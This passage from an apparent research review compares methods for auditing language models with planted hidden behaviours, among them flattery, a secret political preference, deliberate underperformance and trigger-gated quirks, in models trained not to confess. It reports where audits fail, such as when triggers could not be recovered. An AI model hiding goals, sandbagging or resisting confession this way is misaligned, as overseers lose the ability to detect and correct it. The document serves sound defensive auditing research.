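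Another game, by Taylor and colleagues, suggests that outputs alone are sometimes insufficient. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough in that game to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

### Audits by software agents

Sheshadri and colleagues avoided the shortage of human teams by using an AI agent as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret preference for Russia's interests, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a large open-weight model. They planted each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or invented documents that describe the model as having the behaviour. They then trained the copies not to confess, again in two ways, which gave 56 models.

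The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The table shows some of the results.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Outputs | 35.5 |
| Raw text for the model to continue | Outputs | 58.0 |
| User messages for the model to write | Outputs | 53.2 |
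| Forced openings to the model's answers | Outputs | 51.6 |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automatic tester | Outputs | 30.9 |
| Internal push towards honesty | Weights | 22.3 |

Another language model wrote many varied prompts for the three best tools. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat. In two-thirds of the runs that offered raw text continuation, the agent never tried it. The variety of the queries therefore mattered more than the kind of access. A company's chat service may not allow forced openings or raw text continuation, so "outputs" in the table includes more access than many outsiders have.

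Raw text continuation partly makes up for the missing training text, because the model may write something similar to what it learned from. It succeeded in 86.6 and 82.6 per cent of runs on the two groups of models trained on invented documents. One model had a planted tendency to give only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic, which ordinary chat rarely revealed. But when the agent made the model write user messages, the imagined users claimed to work at Anthropic, which gave the agent a clue to the behaviour.

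On the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had stronger training against confessing, no tool raised the success rate more than 2.1 percentage points above that of ordinary chat, and nine of the twelve lowered it. None of the tools supplied the training text, so the study does not measure how much the text would have helped.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of medical language models with planted biases. Audits that used only a model's outputs were more successful the more often the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79. This may explain why such audits work on some models and fail on others. An auditor should therefore be cautious about clearing a model just because it doesn't mention a bias.

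### Activation differences on unrelated text

Some later methods find what a model learned from fine-tuning text without access to that text, but they need the model from before fine-tuning as well as the fine-tuned one. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) does this in four steps.

1. **Run both versions on unrelated text.** The program feeds 10,000 samples of ordinary text to the model from before fine-tuning and the model from after it.
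2. **Average the difference.** It looks at a layer halfway through the network and at the first five *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. For each position *j*, it calculates

   δ*ⱼ* = average over texts of (activations after fine-tuning − activations before).

3. **Turn the difference into words.** One technique lists the tokens that the difference most strongly suggests. Another adds a multiple of δ to the activations while the fine-tuned model answers 20 ordinary prompts, which exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning changed.
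4. **Guess the subject.** An AI agent reads the results, puts a few questions to both versions and describes what the fine-tuning was about.

The method works because averaging cancels the changes specific to each text and keeps the change common to all of them. If fine-tuning shifts two activations by (2, 1) on one text, (2, −1) on another and (2, 0) on a third, the average shift is (2, 0). In one test, the model had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers alone. When the researchers added the average difference to the activations and requested a joke about a barista and a physicist, the answer was about "cat coffee".

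Minder and colleagues tried the method on 33 fine-tuned models, including some with false beliefs, some that gave harmful advice and some that hid a secret word. A grader scored each description from 1 to 5. For the models with false beliefs, a description needed only the right topic, such as cake baking, to score a 2, and needed specific facts to score higher.

| What the agent had | Questions allowed | Graded 2 or more | Graded 4 or more |
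|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

All the agents that asked questions could query both versions of the model, so the large gap comes from the activations, not just from access to the earlier version. This is the best evidence so far that an explainer can learn about withheld text from unrelated queries. These queries usually revealed the text's topic, but much less often its details.

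The method can also work with a version older than the one immediately before the fine-tuning. For five sets of false facts, it worked about as well when the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with the original model from before its chat training. Explainers will often have such a version when they suspect that a model is a modified copy of a public one, but not when they want to know what a company's first release learned from its original training text.

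### Whether planted behaviours are too easy to find

Minder and colleagues suspect that their method works because narrow fine-tuning overfits. If every document is about cake, the model can reduce its errors by making cake-related words more likely everywhere, even in unrelated text. To check, they removed the average difference from the fine-tuned models' activations. All three models they tested then predicted the fine-tuning text less well, and two predicted ordinary text better.

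Ordinary training covers many subjects, so it should leave a weaker constant trace. When the researchers added one ordinary document for every ten about the false facts, the trace shrank considerably. With equal numbers of the two kinds of document, no agent's average grade was above 2. Broad chat training left little or no trace. The method may therefore be least useful for the kind of training most released models have had.

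Szablewski and colleagues found a less regular pattern. They trained 61 small models to show one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines in conversations about the military, and varied the training method while keeping the quirk about equally frequent. One of their tests used an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Mixing an equal amount of unrelated text into the training data made the quirk harder for the oracle to find in two of eight comparisons, made it easier in two and made little difference in four. Adding unrelated text is therefore not a reliable way to make a test realistic.

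The source of the examples mattered more. On average, the oracle identified the quirk 41.1 per cent of the time in models that had learned it directly, but only 16.3 per cent in student models that had learned it from another model's answers. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the quirk was harder to detect in the students because those answers looked like normal conversation and lacked the odd style of purpose-written training text. The strongest results across their tests generally required an earlier model for comparison, and many of the most advanced models have no natural earlier model to use.

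These findings also weaken comparisons between tools in audits of planted behaviours. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours would help as much with ones that arise naturally.

### Training a model to describe its own changes

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) replace the agent's guesswork with training. As with I-Nets, the explainer first makes many artificial examples, here with known answers. The method has four steps.

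1. **Choose thousands of topics**, such as basketball.
2. **Fine-tune a copy of the original model on each topic.** The copy brings up its topic only when the prompt begins with a secret code, and otherwise answers normally.
3. **Train an adapter.** This is a small set of extra weights that the explainer can add to any of the copies. With the adapter added, each copy should name its topic when someone asks what it was trained on.
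4. **Add the adapter to a new model** that somebody else has fine-tuned from the same original, and ask the same question.

The third step minimises

Loss = average over copies *i* of −log(probability that copy *i*, with the adapter, gives the right description).

One adapter has to work for every copy, so it must learn a general way to reveal what a change in the weights has done and cannot just memorise the topics. Goel and colleagues trained it on 4,660 copies and tested it on 100 others, each with a new topic. On a scale from 1 to 5, the descriptions from one model, Qwen3-4B, scored 4.76 on average. The same model's descriptions scored 1.21 without the adapter, and guesses based on its answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter worked almost as well when the secret signal was an invisible character instead of a code.

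When the fine-tuning text was about a news event, a second adapter recovered the headline with an average score of 4.22, although the headline never appeared in the text. Each adapter failed on the other's task, with the topic adapter scoring 1.25 on news and the news adapter 1.22 on topics, about the same as asking without an adapter. As with I-Nets, the invented examples have to resemble the real case, so someone who doesn't know what kind of change to look for cannot be sure they have trained the right adapter.

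The method also failed to reveal when the behaviour appears. Goel and colleagues trained another adapter to name the first three digits of the secret code. It got none of 100 right on any of five models, as random guessing among 1,000 possibilities usually would. They suggest that inferring a trigger from a behaviour may be harder than producing the behaviour. An auditor could therefore learn that a model has a hidden focus on basketball, but not which users, or how many, will encounter it.

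This method also needs the original model, because the explainer has to make thousands of fine-tuned copies of it. The rules of Marks and colleagues' game barred the teams from using the original, so they could not have used this method or activation differences.

If both versions are available, a simpler comparison is also worth trying. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that a language model describing the differences between two models in words did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders.

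### Sparse autoencoders depend on the text used to fit them

A sparse autoencoder does not need an earlier version of the model, but it does need text. The explainer runs the text through the model, records the activations *h* at one layer, and fits two sets of weights, *W* and *V*:

Features = σ(*Wh* + *b*), rebuilt activations = *V* × features + *c*.

Here *b* and *c* are constants, and σ is a function that sets most features to zero. Fitting makes the rebuilt activations as close as possible to the originals while keeping only a few features active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as French text or a harmful request.

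Suppose a layer has two activations, and a refusal shows up as (1.2, 1.6). An autoencoder with a feature in the direction (0.6, 0.8) can describe this as 2 units of that feature, and a person could label the feature "refusal". An autoencoder with only the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) needs 1.2 units of one and 1.6 of the other. It rebuilds the activations equally well, but no single feature means refusal. If the text used to fit the autoencoder contains hardly any refusals, the autoencoder gains little by keeping a feature for them.

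*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* shows this in a real model, a small version of the chat model Qwen. The researchers trained one autoencoder on general web text and another on conversations. Both used the same model, 400 million tokens of text and 32,768 features. The researchers then measured the direction in which the model's activations differ between harmful and harmless requests. A single feature from the conversation autoencoder reconstructed this direction at least as well as 32 features from the web-text autoencoder.

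The usual check, which measures how much of the variation in the activations an autoencoder reproduces, would hardly have revealed the problem. On conversations, the autoencoder fitted to web text reproduced 75 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for the one fitted to conversations. The choice of text also mattered more than the version of the model. An autoencoder fitted to conversations in the model from before chat training captured the direction better than one fitted to web text in the chat model. The study used one small model and fitted one autoencoder for each combination, so the size of these effects may vary.

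Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders fitted to smaller amounts of data with one fitted to 500 million tokens. Those fitted to 5 million tokens rebuilt activations nearly as well, but for Gemma-2-2B, only 2 per cent of the features closely matched those of the 500-million-token autoencoder. With 50 million tokens, the share was 29 per cent. Autoencoders fitted to unusually varied activations instead of random ones often had features that were easier to describe, but they rebuilt typical activations less well.

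Some of the mismatch comes from the autoencoders' random starting values rather than the text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) fitted autoencoders to the same model and the same text from different random starting values. For one large autoencoder on Llama 3 8B, the versions shared only 30 per cent of their features. A feature found in one autoencoder is therefore a hint to follow up, and a missing feature is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

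Autoencoders have a similarly mixed record in audits. Besides the success in Marks and colleagues' game, they helped Sheshadri and colleagues' agent find one group's opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone. With raw text continuation, the agent found it in 15 of 16. Across all the models in Sheshadri and colleagues' study, autoencoders helped little. They did not help in Zhong and colleagues' test, where accuracy was 74.9 per cent with them and 75.0 per cent without.

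### Text that the model writes itself

When the training text is withheld, researchers can have the model write a substitute. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) gave each model only the start-of-document marker, let it generate about 100 million tokens, and fitted autoencoders to the result. They reasoned that a model's own text reflects the distribution it learned, so that text should contain little that the model never learned to handle.

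To test this, they fitted two autoencoders to each text from different random starting values and counted how many features the two shared. Two features matched if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and each could match only one other. For Pythia 2.8B, an open model, the autoencoders shared 29 per cent of their features with its own text, 23 per cent with text from a smaller Pythia model, and between 13 and 22 per cent with three collections of written instructions. Pythia had no training in following instructions, so this supports the idea that unfamiliar text makes features less stable.

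Public web text was a stronger baseline. The table gives the percentage of shared features for two web collections, the Pile and FineWeb, and for each model's own text.

| Model | The Pile | FineWeb | Own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 54.1 | 52.1 | 52.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57.8 | 57.9 | 55.2 |
| Gemma 2B | 38.9 | 42.3 | 38.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.2 | 22.5 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.7 | 9.4 | 9.1 |

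The models' own text came last in four of the five rows. Cho and colleagues think web text is varied enough to cover what these models learned, while the generated text was too narrow. The first tokens of Gemma's documents, for example, covered only 0.4 per cent of its vocabulary.

The generated text did better on other measures. Cho and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the rebuilt activations, for tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. Autoencoders trained on the model's own text gave the most accurate classifier in 12 of 18 comparisons, though often by a small margin. In five of seven models, they also had the fewest "fake" features, which respond often to random strings of tokens. But these features made up less than 0.6 per cent of the total whichever text was used, so there was little room for improvement.

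A model's own output is therefore a reasonable fallback, and may be more useful for models of proteins or robot movements, where no public collection is as broad as the web. It is less promising for finding hidden behaviour. A model that reacts only to a particular code will seldom generate that code by chance, so the autoencoder would have almost no examples to learn a feature from.
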